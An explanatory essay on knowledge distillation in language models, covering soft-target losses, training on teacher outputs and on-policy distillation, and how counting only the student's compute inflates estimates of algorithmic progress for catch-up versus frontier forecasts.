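# Distillation in the measurement of AI algorithmic progress, and whether it should be restricted

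## What distillation is and how gains in training efficiency are measured

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, which is usually larger or more capable. Developers use it to make small models that are cheap to run. It also lets a developer with little hardware reach abilities that another developer first spent a great deal to create. This second use has led to commercial complaints and made efficiency gains harder to measure. Researchers track training efficiency by measuring how much computation it takes to reach a given level of ability, and how fast that amount falls. The factor by which it falls each year is called algorithmic progress, although it reflects better data as well as better algorithms. If a researcher counts only the computation used to train the student and omits the teacher's, the gain from distillation can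 be mistaken for a better algorithm.

The largest of Google's Gemma 2 models, which anyone can download, came out in the summer of 2024 and has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In March 2025, *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), by the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind, described a new model with 4 billion parameters, about a seventh as many, as "competitive with" it. The team had changed the attention layers and the recipe for post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It had also trained every Gemma 3 model with distillation, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the use of a teacher model in both pre-training and post-training. The benchmark scores don't show how much each of these changes contributed to the improvement.

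The same thing happened a generation later. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* reports that the small E4B version scores 58.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 42.4% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka treats such jumps with caution because Google ran the older model without a thinking mode and the comparison does not separate the effects of architecture, data, pre-training and post-training.

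### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model does not produce a word directly. For every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) it computes a score, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed training a small network to reproduce the full set of probabilities that a large network, or a group of them, assigns. Their networks classified images and speech, but the method carries over to text, where the classes are the possible next tokens. It uses a softmax with an extra setting, the temperature T:

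p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit of option i. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher T flattens the probabilities, so that the unlikely options start to count in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and that only three words are possible.

| Next word | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student's logit | Student, T = 2 |
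|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 0.876 | 0.690 | 2 | 0.384 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.118 | 0.254 | 2 | 0.384 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.006 | 0.057 | 1 | 0.233 |

The student cannot yet tell Canberra from Sydney. Training lowers a loss with two parts:

L = a · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − a) · H(y, q′)

The cross-entropy is H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i. For a given teacher, it is smallest when the student's probabilities q equal the teacher's p, both at the raised temperature. The second part compares the student's ordinary probabilities q′, at T = 1, with the correct answer y. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on this part. The gradients of the soft part shrink as 1/T², and the factor T² compensates for this. Without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two parts.

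The gradient from the soft part pushes each of the student's logits by (q_i − p_i)/T, which in the example moves Canberra up by 0.153, Sydney down by 0.065 and Melbourne down by 0.088. Training on the correct word alone would push Sydney down by 0.42 and Melbourne by only 0.16, because the student currently rates Sydney higher. Sydney would then be penalized most, even though it is the more sensible mistake. The teacher's probabilities correct for this because they also rank the wrong answers.

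Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities at T = 20, it made 74 errors. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

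Developers distill language models by applying the same kind of loss at every position in a text and summing over the whole vocabulary (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). Google made the smaller Gemma 2 models this way, with the 27-billion-parameter version as the teacher, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026).

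### Training on what the teacher writes

A developer who wants to learn from a competitor's model can rarely see its probabilities, only its text. The developer sends the teacher prompts, stores the answers, and trains the student to predict each token of each answer, as if the answers were web pages. In principle, this loses little information, because the average over many answers approaches the teacher's probabilities. In the example above, a teacher sampled at T = 1 would write "Canberra" about 88 times in a hundred and "Sydney" about 12 times. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) also notes that sampled sequences give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. The estimate is noisy, though, because each answer shows only one draw at each position and nothing about the alternatives.

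Text of this kind is a form of synthetic data, which means training data written by a model. Training on it is distillation when the model that wrote it is stronger than the one being trained, so a model training on its own filtered exercises doesn't qualify. The research institute Epoch AI notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that people often use the word distillation for training on a frontier model's outputs, and considers this inaccurate. But there is a good reason for the broader usage, since someone else's computation went into the training signal whether the student copies probabilities or text.

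In a more recent variant, the student copies the teacher's written reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had its reasoning model R1 write out its working and answers for a large set of problems, then trained smaller models on both. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page et al., 2026) puts the training set at about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. The smaller models had already been pre-trained as members of other families, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Their size still limited how much they learned from R1. In Epoch AI's table of results, R1 solves 79.8% of the problems in the AIME mathematics competition, while its 32-billion-parameter student solves 72.6% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student solves 28.9%.

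### Grading the student's own attempts

A known weakness of copying is that the student trains on text the teacher wrote but, in use, has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it reaches a situation for which it saw no examples in training, and further mistakes become more likely. Song and Zheng cite the classic result on imitation that a small error rate ε per step can add up, in the worst case, to a total error of order εT² over a sequence of T steps.

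On-policy distillation addresses this by moving the teacher to the student's own attempts. The student writes an answer. The teacher then reads it and computes, for each token the student chose, how probable it would have found that token in that place. Training rewards or penalises each token by the difference

r_t = log p_teacher(y_t) − log p_student(y_t)

where both probabilities are conditional on everything before position t. A token that the teacher finds likelier than the student did gets a positive reward, and an unlikely one gets a penalty. Averaged over the student's own text, −r_t is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's.

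Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but a student model with 4 billion parameters treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens. A reward based only on the final answer could not have shown where the reasoning went wrong.

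Developers often use both kinds, one after the other. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen Team first trained its small models on teacher-written responses, then had them write their own responses and trained them to match the logits of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters.

### Who can use which method

These methods require different degrees of access to the teacher, which matters for any attempt to control distillation. Matching probabilities requires the teacher's scores for the whole vocabulary, and normally a vocabulary that both models share. Token-by-token grading requires only the teacher's probability for the token that the student chose. A customer who buys answers through an API, the paid interface to a model that runs on its owner's machines, usually cannot get either. *SODA* (2026) therefore classes the standard on-policy methods as inapplicable to closed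 frontier models. When a model's weights are openly released, anyone who can run it can read its probabilities.

Researchers can also grade a student's attempts from text alone. In the setting of *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher and the student each write several answers to a prompt, and the student gets feedback based on a comparison of the two sets. Song and Zheng describe two versions. One trains a separate model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student when its answers are taken for the teacher's. The other uses the differences between the answers to create a grading rubric for each prompt. Both versions give feedback on the student's own mistakes, but they grade whole responses, so the feedback lacks token-by-token detail.

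| Method | What the developer needs from the teacher | Is paid access to answers enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching output probabilities | Probabilities over the vocabulary, in practice the weights | No |
| Training on teacher-written text | Answers | Yes |
| Training on written reasoning | Answers with the working shown | Yes, if the seller shows the working |
| On-policy, graded by token | Probability of each token the student wrote | Usually not |
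| On-policy, graded by response | Answers to the same prompts | Yes |

Whether the seller's terms allow such training is a separate, contested question. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of distilling from its Claude models.

### Why a teacher's output teaches more

Ordinary text gives a model only the token that came next, while distillation gives the student the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Hinton and colleagues argued that these probabilities, called soft targets, carry much more information per training case and make the gradient vary less from case to case, so the student can often train on much less data and with a higher learning rate.

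Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward gives a model far less information per attempt than distillation does. The model attempts a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The reward carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took a hundred tokens or ten thousand. Thinking Machines Lab describes this as O(1) bits per attempt, compared with O(N) for distillation, where N is the number of tokens.

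Teacher-written text without probabilities gives the student no more information per token than a web page does. It helps because the developer can choose prompts that exercise the wanted skill, and because the answers can spell out intermediate steps that human authors tend to skip. For reasoning, Thinking Machines Lab suggests a further explanation. Reinforcement learning spends most of its compute finding strategies by chance and testing them, whereas a student that imitates the result needs to learn only the final strategy. If that is right, the student's developer does save compute, but only because someone else already spent it on the search.

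Song and Zheng report that, for a student of fixed size and training budget, a stronger teacher helps up to a point and then makes the student worse. A student trained to imitate a teacher's text can also pick up the teacher's style and confident tone without its accuracy, which makes weak imitations look better than they are.

### Counting training compute

To compare one training recipe with another, researchers need a common unit, and they mostly use training compute: the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, that go into training a model. For the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a short formula gives a good approximation:

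C = 6 · N · D

Training a model takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Wani and colleagues explain that each token takes about 2 operations per parameter to process, a multiplication and an addition, and about 4 more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, they get 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A teacher that only generates or scores text doesn't adjust its parameters, so it uses about 2ND, where N is the teacher's number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens it processes.

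Many large models divide their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only some of them for any given token. Only the parameters used for that token count as active. Wani and colleagues estimate that generating 600 million tokens with R1 takes 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, based on its full 685 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, R1 activates only 37 billion per token, which reduces the result of the same formula to 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about eighteen times less.

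The formula also gives a rough estimate of training compute in the Gemma case. Google trained the older 27-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, which took 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 12 trillion tokens. If the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on as many, its own training took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventh of the older model's; with fewer tokens, it would have taken even less. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the Gemma 3 teacher or to score the text with it.

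### From compute to algorithmic progress

When capability is plotted against training compute for models that share one recipe, the points form a rising curve. A better recipe moves the curve to the left, because the same capability now takes less compute. Epoch AI, in an essay on AI software progress, calls the size of this shift the compute efficiency gain and multiplies it by the actual compute to get "effective compute". For example, if last year's recipe needed 10²⁴ FLOP for some score and this year's needs a quarter of that, a developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP this year has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by last year's standard. The developer can expect the score that last year's recipe would have reached with that much compute. The definition includes gains from any source, such as new architectures, cleaner data or a good teacher model.

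The picture holds only if the old and new curves run parallel, and they may not. In the experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with compute, so no single number describes the gain.

Measuring capability also requires a scale, and a single benchmark makes a poor one because models reach its ceiling within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and chose the values that brought σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)) as close as possible to the observed scores, where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different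 scale. A single number cannot describe a model fully. For example, Claude models do better than this scale predicts at coding and worse on a test with images.

One way to estimate progress is to fit a line through the models that used the least training compute to reach a fixed capability. Ho and colleagues took a narrow band of the capability scale and found the first model in it with a known training compute. They then selected each later model in the band that used less compute than any before it, and fitted a line wherever there were at least three such models. The slope shows how fast the compute requirement falls. The method assumes little about how compute produces capability, but it often relies on only a handful of points, so one model with unusually low compute can greatly change the slope. Ho and colleagues treat it only as a check on their main results.

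For those main results they fitted a model to the data:

C_m = k log F_m + b

F_m is the training compute of model m, the slope k is how much capability rises with log compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k within model families that share algorithms and data but differ in compute, such as Meta's LLaMA models, then calculated b for every model and measured its average yearly rise, Δb. Since F_m = exp((C_m − b)/k), a rise of Δb divides the compute needed for any fixed capability by exp(Δb/k). That factor is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

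Because of the exponent, the result is very sensitive to the slope k, which is uncertain. If Δb = 0.2, again an invented figure, the compute requirement falls by a factor of 2.7 a year with k = 0.2 and by a factor of 7.4 with k = 0.1. The result also depends on which models' b the researcher tracks over time. The researcher could track the most capable models at each date or those with the highest b. The second choice favours models that perform well with little compute of their own.

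In both methods, F_m covers only the model's own final training run. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their main dataset because compute from other sources, such as a teacher or large amounts of synthetic data, might heavily influence the relation they wanted to measure. But developers often do not disclose how they trained a model, so outsiders cannot always tell which models to drop. Ho and colleagues think even o3, which OpenAI released as a frontier model, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

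## When distillation distorts an estimate of progress

Whether to exclude distilled models depends on what the estimate is for. A confound is something that affects a measurement but isn't what the researcher set out to measure. Distillation confounds an estimate of algorithmic progress if it lowers the training compute that models need for a given capability, if the size of this effect changes over the period studied, and if the researcher wants to measure something other than this effect.

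Gaps in the available data make this distortion more likely. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, its compute estimates, on which much of this research relies, include a model's pre-training and post-training but leave out extras such as generating synthetic data.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

After a model first reaches a capability, other developers can usually match it with less and less compute. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed falls. Frontier progress is the capability that better methods add to the most capable models at a given amount of compute, when no stronger model exists to learn from. Aaron Scher makes a similar distinction in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

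Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating a counterfactual, such as how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with the compute of a later year. Nobody trained those models, so researchers train a series of smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate.

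Distillation is only one reason the two rates may differ. Scher points out that a breakthrough also shows others that the result is possible, and that the methods may leak. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing little more than the outline of its architecture. However, if extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms could matter more there than they do for followers.

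In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Well below the frontier, better methods mattered far more, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would any other technique that mainly helps small models.

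### The distillation factor

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reaches a certain score with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, a student reaches the same score with 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute requirement seems to have fallen by a factor of 10. But without a teacher, the same recipe would have needed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach that score.

The distillation factor D is the compute that a recipe needs for a given capability without a teacher, divided by what it needs with one. Here it is 4. The apparent gain splits into two parts:

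10²⁵ / 10²⁴ = (10²⁵ / 4 × 10²⁴) × (4 × 10²⁴ / 10²⁴) = 2.5 × 4 = 10

Better methods reduced the compute needed by 2.5×, and the teacher reduced it by a further 4×. Catch-up progress is therefore 10×, the total reduction in the compute the follower needed. Only the 2.5× is relevant to progress at the frontier, and even that figure may not hold for larger models. For example, in experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

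In practice, the 4 × 10²⁴ figure is hard to know, because developers rarely train the same model a second time without its teacher. Outsiders can observe the 10× but have to infer how much of it comes from distillation.

Distillation can enter the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, C_m = k log F_m + b, in two places. One is b, the quality of the recipe, which distillation raises by k · ln D. With the slope of k = 0.2 from the earlier example, a factor of D = 4 adds 0.28 to b, more than the yearly rise of 0.2 assumed in that example.

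Distillation can also flatten the slope. Suppose a model family has one large model, trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and one small model, trained with 10²⁴. Without distillation, their capabilities would differ by 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46. If the developer distilled the small model from the large one and D is 4, the gap shrinks to 0.18, and a researcher who draws a line through the two points finds a slope k of 0.08 instead of 0.2. Because the estimate of progress is exp(Δb/k), the researcher would conclude from a rise in b of 0.2 a year that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 12 a year, when the correct factor is 2.7.

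So Ho and colleagues had good reason to worry about the relation between compute and capability, but a flat slope doesn't prove that a developer used distillation. In their data, the Llama 3.1 family has a flatter slope than the two older Llama families, even though, as far as they knew, Meta had not distilled the smaller Llama 3.1 models. They could not explain why the slope was flatter.

### Applying the definitions

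The invented numbers also show what happens in four situations that a forecaster might care about.

| Situation | Catch-up gain over the year | Frontier gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| A developer distils its own larger model | 10× | 2.5× |
| A follower distils a rival's model | 10× | 2.5× |
| Every teacher becomes unavailable | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| The student goes on to surpass its teacher | 10× up to the teacher's level | About 3.3× |

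A developer that distils its own model gets a cheaper product, but its best model is no better than before. According to Epoch AI, if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets developers reach existing capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't get higher capabilities out of 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer may release only the student and keep the teacher private. The student then appears in a researcher's dataset as the strongest model of its time, and its low compute looks like frontier progress. A student can even be ready before its teacher. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models with a much larger model, Behemoth, as the teacher while Behemoth was still in training.

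When a follower distils a rival's model, the arithmetic is the same except that a different developer trained the teacher. Here an observer can overestimate the follower's skill. A developer that matches a leader with a tenth of the compute seems to have methods ten times as efficient, but in this example they are 2.5 times as efficient as those the leader used a year earlier. The leader's methods have probably improved since then too.

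A complete loss of teachers is the least realistic of these situations. Nobody can recall open weights that others have already downloaded, so followers would lose only the teachers that are stronger than the best open model. They could, however, lose teachers for capabilities near the frontier. Epoch AI expects that leading developers could keep their most powerful models to themselves or sell access only to selected customers.

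A student that surpasses its teacher is harder to classify. A developer might distil last year's best model for a quick start, then continue with reinforcement learning until the new model is better than any other. Once the model passes its teacher, the developer has nothing stronger to copy, but it can use the compute it saved on the rest of the run. With distillation, a developer with a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP reaches the teacher's level using 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 4 × 10²⁴. If the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP saved adds to the budget, the developer gets as far as it would have with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no teacher. The frontier gain is 2.5 × 1.3, or about 3.3×.

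This saving does count toward frontier progress, because no stronger model existed when the developer trained this one. Distillation can therefore help move the frontier, but by much less than the factor of 4 suggests. Distillation also matters for competition. Epoch AI sees training on a rival's outputs mainly as a way to catch up, and adds that catching up makes it easier to overtake the rival later.

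### Levels and rates

A large distillation factor does not by itself bias a yearly rate. Suppose that every model in a dataset, old and new, needed a quarter of the compute that it would have needed without a teacher. All the points on the graph lie lower by the same amount, and the line through them has the same slope. The rate changes only if D changes over the period. Over t years:

measured yearly factor = true yearly factor × (D_end / D_start)^(1/t)

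If D rises from 1 to 4 over two years, it doubles the measured yearly factor, so true progress of 3× a year appears as 6×. If the same rise takes four years, progress appears as 4.2×. A dataset that begins after D has settled at 4 gives 3× again. A fall in D biases the estimate downward. If sellers began to hide their models' reasoning and D fell from 4 to 2 within a year, true progress of 3× would appear as 1.5×.

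How D changes depends partly on how the researcher picks the models. To measure catch-up, the researcher starts with the first model that reached a given capability. Leaving aside unreleased models, it had no stronger teacher, so D starts at 1. Every later model in the series may have had a stronger teacher, so D tends to rise within each series even if nobody has improved distillation in years. The effect is strongest over short periods. If a follower distils the leader's model within six months and D jumps from 1 to 4, the yearly rate comes out 16 times too high as a measure of better methods. In a series of the best models at each date, D should stay closer to 1.

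The distortion also depends on the share of distilled models. If that share rises from zero to half of a dataset and D is 4 for each distilled model, the geometric mean of the factor rises from 1 to 2. The distortion is larger for a researcher who tracks only the models with the lowest compute, because a single distilled model can set the trend.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of distillation once models have been trained. They explain a model's score by its training compute, release period, developer and a model-specific remainder. If the whole industry began to use teachers at about the same time, the benefit would appear in the period term, which corresponds to a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency over their sample. If one developer always had a good teacher, the benefit would appear in that developer's constant. Mertens and colleagues list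 teacher models as one of the things this constant captures, along with good datasets and engineering. Microsoft has the highest constant, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers, and it used the stronger GPT-4o to write training material for phi-4. This is consistent with a large contribution from teachers, but the regression cannot separate that contribution from the effect of Microsoft's other methods.

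People disagree about whether D keeps rising. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* proposes that distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has been falling by a factor of 3 a year. As the largest models get better, so do the small models that learn from them. One reader objected that inventing distillation brings a large gain once and should not cause continuing improvement on that scale. The argument is about running models, but it applies equally to training them. D can rise as long as a better teacher makes the student better. Song and Zheng observe that an ever stronger teacher eventually harms a student of fixed size, which suggests that the rise has a limit.

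### Whether to leave distilled models out

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models mainly because they were concerned with the frontier, and they thought many of the distilled models in their data were smaller versions of frontier models, made to be cheaper to serve. Scher calls this exclusion "unprincipled" for catch-up progress. He argues that developers will by default use existing models to help train later ones, whether by writing synthetic data, supplying probabilities or doing part of the research and engineering. An estimate of catch-up progress that excludes this help therefore describes conditions that followers don't face.

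Scher is right about catch-up. Someone who wants to know how soon a follower will match today's best model has no reason to ignore distillation, the cheapest way to do it. But the argument doesn't apply to progress at the frontier, where by definition there is no stronger model to distill from, and Scher doesn't claim in the post that it does. Much of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies whether it means the rate of catch-up or the rate of frontier progress.

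Exclusion has problems even for the frontier. Developers don't disclose all distillation, and Ho and colleagues could not say how much synthetic data should disqualify a model. They therefore repeated the analysis with distilled models included and got a similar rate. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the sample without known distilled models may still contain undisclosed ones. Exclusion also discards useful information. In the invented example, dropping the student removes both the 4× that came from the teacher and the 2.5× that came from a better recipe. It would be better to keep the student and divide its apparent gain by D, but D is unknown.

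Scher concedes that developers cannot always use existing models in this way. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude, and a company can offer many levels of access that rule out some uses. This matters more than the post recognizes, because if access can end, the catch-up rate depends on who may use which model as well as on the state of the technology. The measured 10×, which includes distilled models, is the right figure for forecasting next year's catch-up if access stays the same. A government that wants to know what a restriction would do also needs the 2.5×, which cannot be recovered from an estimate that combines the two parts.

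### When benchmark scores flatter the student

Distillation can distort the measure of capability as well as the measure of compute. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be more likely to be "benchmaxxed", meaning they do well on particular benchmarks but less well in general. For example, OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of remembered knowledge.

Suppose the student in the invented example matches the older model's benchmark score, but across a wider range of work is only as good as a model trained with the same recipe, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no teacher. The distillation factor is then 4 on the benchmark but 2 in general use. Real catch-up progress was therefore 2.5 × 2 = 5×, half the 10× measured on the benchmark.

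Leaving out the teacher's compute distorts only estimates of frontier progress, but inflated benchmark scores also distort estimates of catch-up, which weakens the case for including distilled models without further checks. Using an index built from many benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ho and colleagues think their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch AI found the largest savings from distillation in mathematics. In its essay on software progress, Epoch AI says that tuning to benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since models do generalise to some extent. Epoch AI was writing about models in general, though, and the scores of distilled models may deserve a larger discount.

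Models that reason at length, which is one of the skills students copy, also distort estimates that count only training compute. These models need less compute for training but use more when they answer. Scher compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the benchmarks. Scher considers this a minor concern for catastrophic risk, because running a model for a harmful task usually costs little. Leaving out the extra tokens matters much more when comparing the total cost of two models.

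### Forecasts of how capabilities spread

Catch-up progress is the relevant rate for forecasting diffusion, meaning how soon less well-funded groups will be able to do what only the leaders can do today. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes between the access effect of better efficiency, where a given performance takes less compute over time, and the performance effect, where a given amount of compute produces a better model. In the paper's example, a large investor is the first to reach a dangerous capability. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, but by then the large investor has more advanced capabilities.

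Ordinary improvements in method bring both the access effect and the performance effect to everyone. Distillation gives followers a strong access effect but gives the leader little or no performance effect, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Forecasts that treat all efficiency gains alike will therefore overestimate how far ahead the leader is.

The choice of rate for algorithmic progress can change a forecast by years. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. It warns that thresholds based on training compute would have to come down, and that dangerous models might eventually need so little compute that developers could train them on small, unmonitored clusters. The compute requirement would fall by a factor of a thousand in 6.3 years at 3× a year and in 1.7 years at 60×.

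But the high end of that range is Scher's estimate for catch-up, which includes distillation. It applies after someone has trained a model with the dangerous capability and others can learn from it. Until then, there is no model to distill that capability from, so the slower rate is the better guide to how soon a small group could reach it first. If such a model existed but its owner kept it closed, the rate would probably be in between, because followers could still learn from weaker models.

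### Forecasts of AI-driven AI research

Frontier progress matters most for a different forecast. If AI systems can improve the methods for training AI, the better systems that result might improve them further, and progress could accelerate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this loop. They write A for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, and C for the capability of AI systems. The speed at which A improves is Ȧ. With human labour and compute held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

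ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity changes when the second rises by 1%. The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is negative if ideas get harder to find. The product is the effect of the loop through AI, in which better efficiency makes models more capable and more capable models speed up research.

The loop requires ε(C, A) to be high for the models that do the research. Distillation raises measured efficiency but does little to improve the best model a lab can train with a fixed amount of compute. In the invented example, A seems to rise tenfold in a year, but for the most capable models it rises only 2.5-fold, which is 40% of the apparent rise on the logarithmic scale that elasticities use. A forecaster who used the tenfold catch-up figure to model the loop would overstate how much capability the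 next round of research gains from better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate A with the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance in pre-training. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. This is a catch-up figure, since OpenAI had already reached that level in 2019. They note that a fuller account would include performance on practical tasks and the effects of scale, and they list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns. They tentatively estimate that acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the current gain at about 9% and rising.

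In Epoch AI's discussion of the same question, the answer depends partly on the rate chosen. Some earlier analyses assumed that efficiency improves by 3× a year, but Epoch AI's best guess is now about 10×. Taken alone, the higher rate makes a runaway acceleration look more likely, because the same research effort appears to have achieved more. To the extent that the 10× includes savings from distillation, it overstates what that effort achieved at the frontier. Epoch AI makes a similar correction for gains from scaling up training compute, and considers a runaway acceleration less likely than it did before looking into the evidence.

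Distillation can still speed up AI research in another way. If a small student does some research tasks nearly as well as its teacher, a lab can run many more copies of the student than of the teacher on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute for running models as a separate input to research, so this benefit counts toward that input and not toward A.

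## How much training compute distillation saves

A developer could measure the distillation factor directly by training the same model twice, once with a teacher and once without, until both reached the same score. Researchers have come close to this for small models and for single stages of training. Most evidence on larger models lacks either a record of the compute or a baseline trained without a teacher.

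### Distillation against reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two training runs that started from the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. In one, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on 800,000 samples generated with R1. In the other, it trained the model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled model scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for the model trained without a teacher. It also scored higher on GPQA Diamond (62.1% compared with 55.0%) and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (57.2% compared with 40.2%).

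DeepSeek does not report how much compute each run used, but a rough estimate is possible. Each step of the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, used 512 answers. If the 32B run did the same, the model generated and trained on about 5.1 million answers. Generating a token and training on it takes about 8 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for fine-tuning on a token from R1's answers. If the answers were the same length in both runs, reinforcement learning used about 8.5 times as much compute as one pass over the 800,000 samples, and still produced lower scores. If DeepSeek made two passes, the ratio is about 4.3.

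The gap may be wider for smaller models. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before the first reasoning model existed, so its training data could not contain another model's reasoning. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while R1's 7B student, built on a newer base, scored 55.5%. In earlier trials with other models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. If a small model cannot reach a score without a teacher, however much compute is used, the distillation factor for that score has no finite value.

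*Qwen3 Technical Report*, by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, compares the GPU hours used for reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher grades the student's own attempts. An 8B model began at 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The team used only mathematics and coding questions, and distillation also did better on coding, at 60.3% against 52.9%.

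The same experiment suggests that distillation gave the model abilities that reinforcement learning did not. The Qwen Team also measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, this share was 90.0% both at the start and after reinforcement learning, but 93.3% after distillation. Reinforcement learning instead made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

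However, both runs started from a model that had already trained on teacher-written answers, so neither gives a baseline without a teacher. The tenfold difference is therefore the saving from additional distillation. The students' scores also differ, so the ratio could be higher at equal performance.

### What the method of distillation changes

Thinking Machines Lab repeated Alibaba's approach and counted the FLOP used. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. Extrapolating from that improvement, it estimated that reaching 70% through continued fine-tuning would require about 2 million prompts and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the student. Starting from the same 60% model, on-policy distillation reached 70% with 77,000 prompts and 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the compute to grade the student's attempts.

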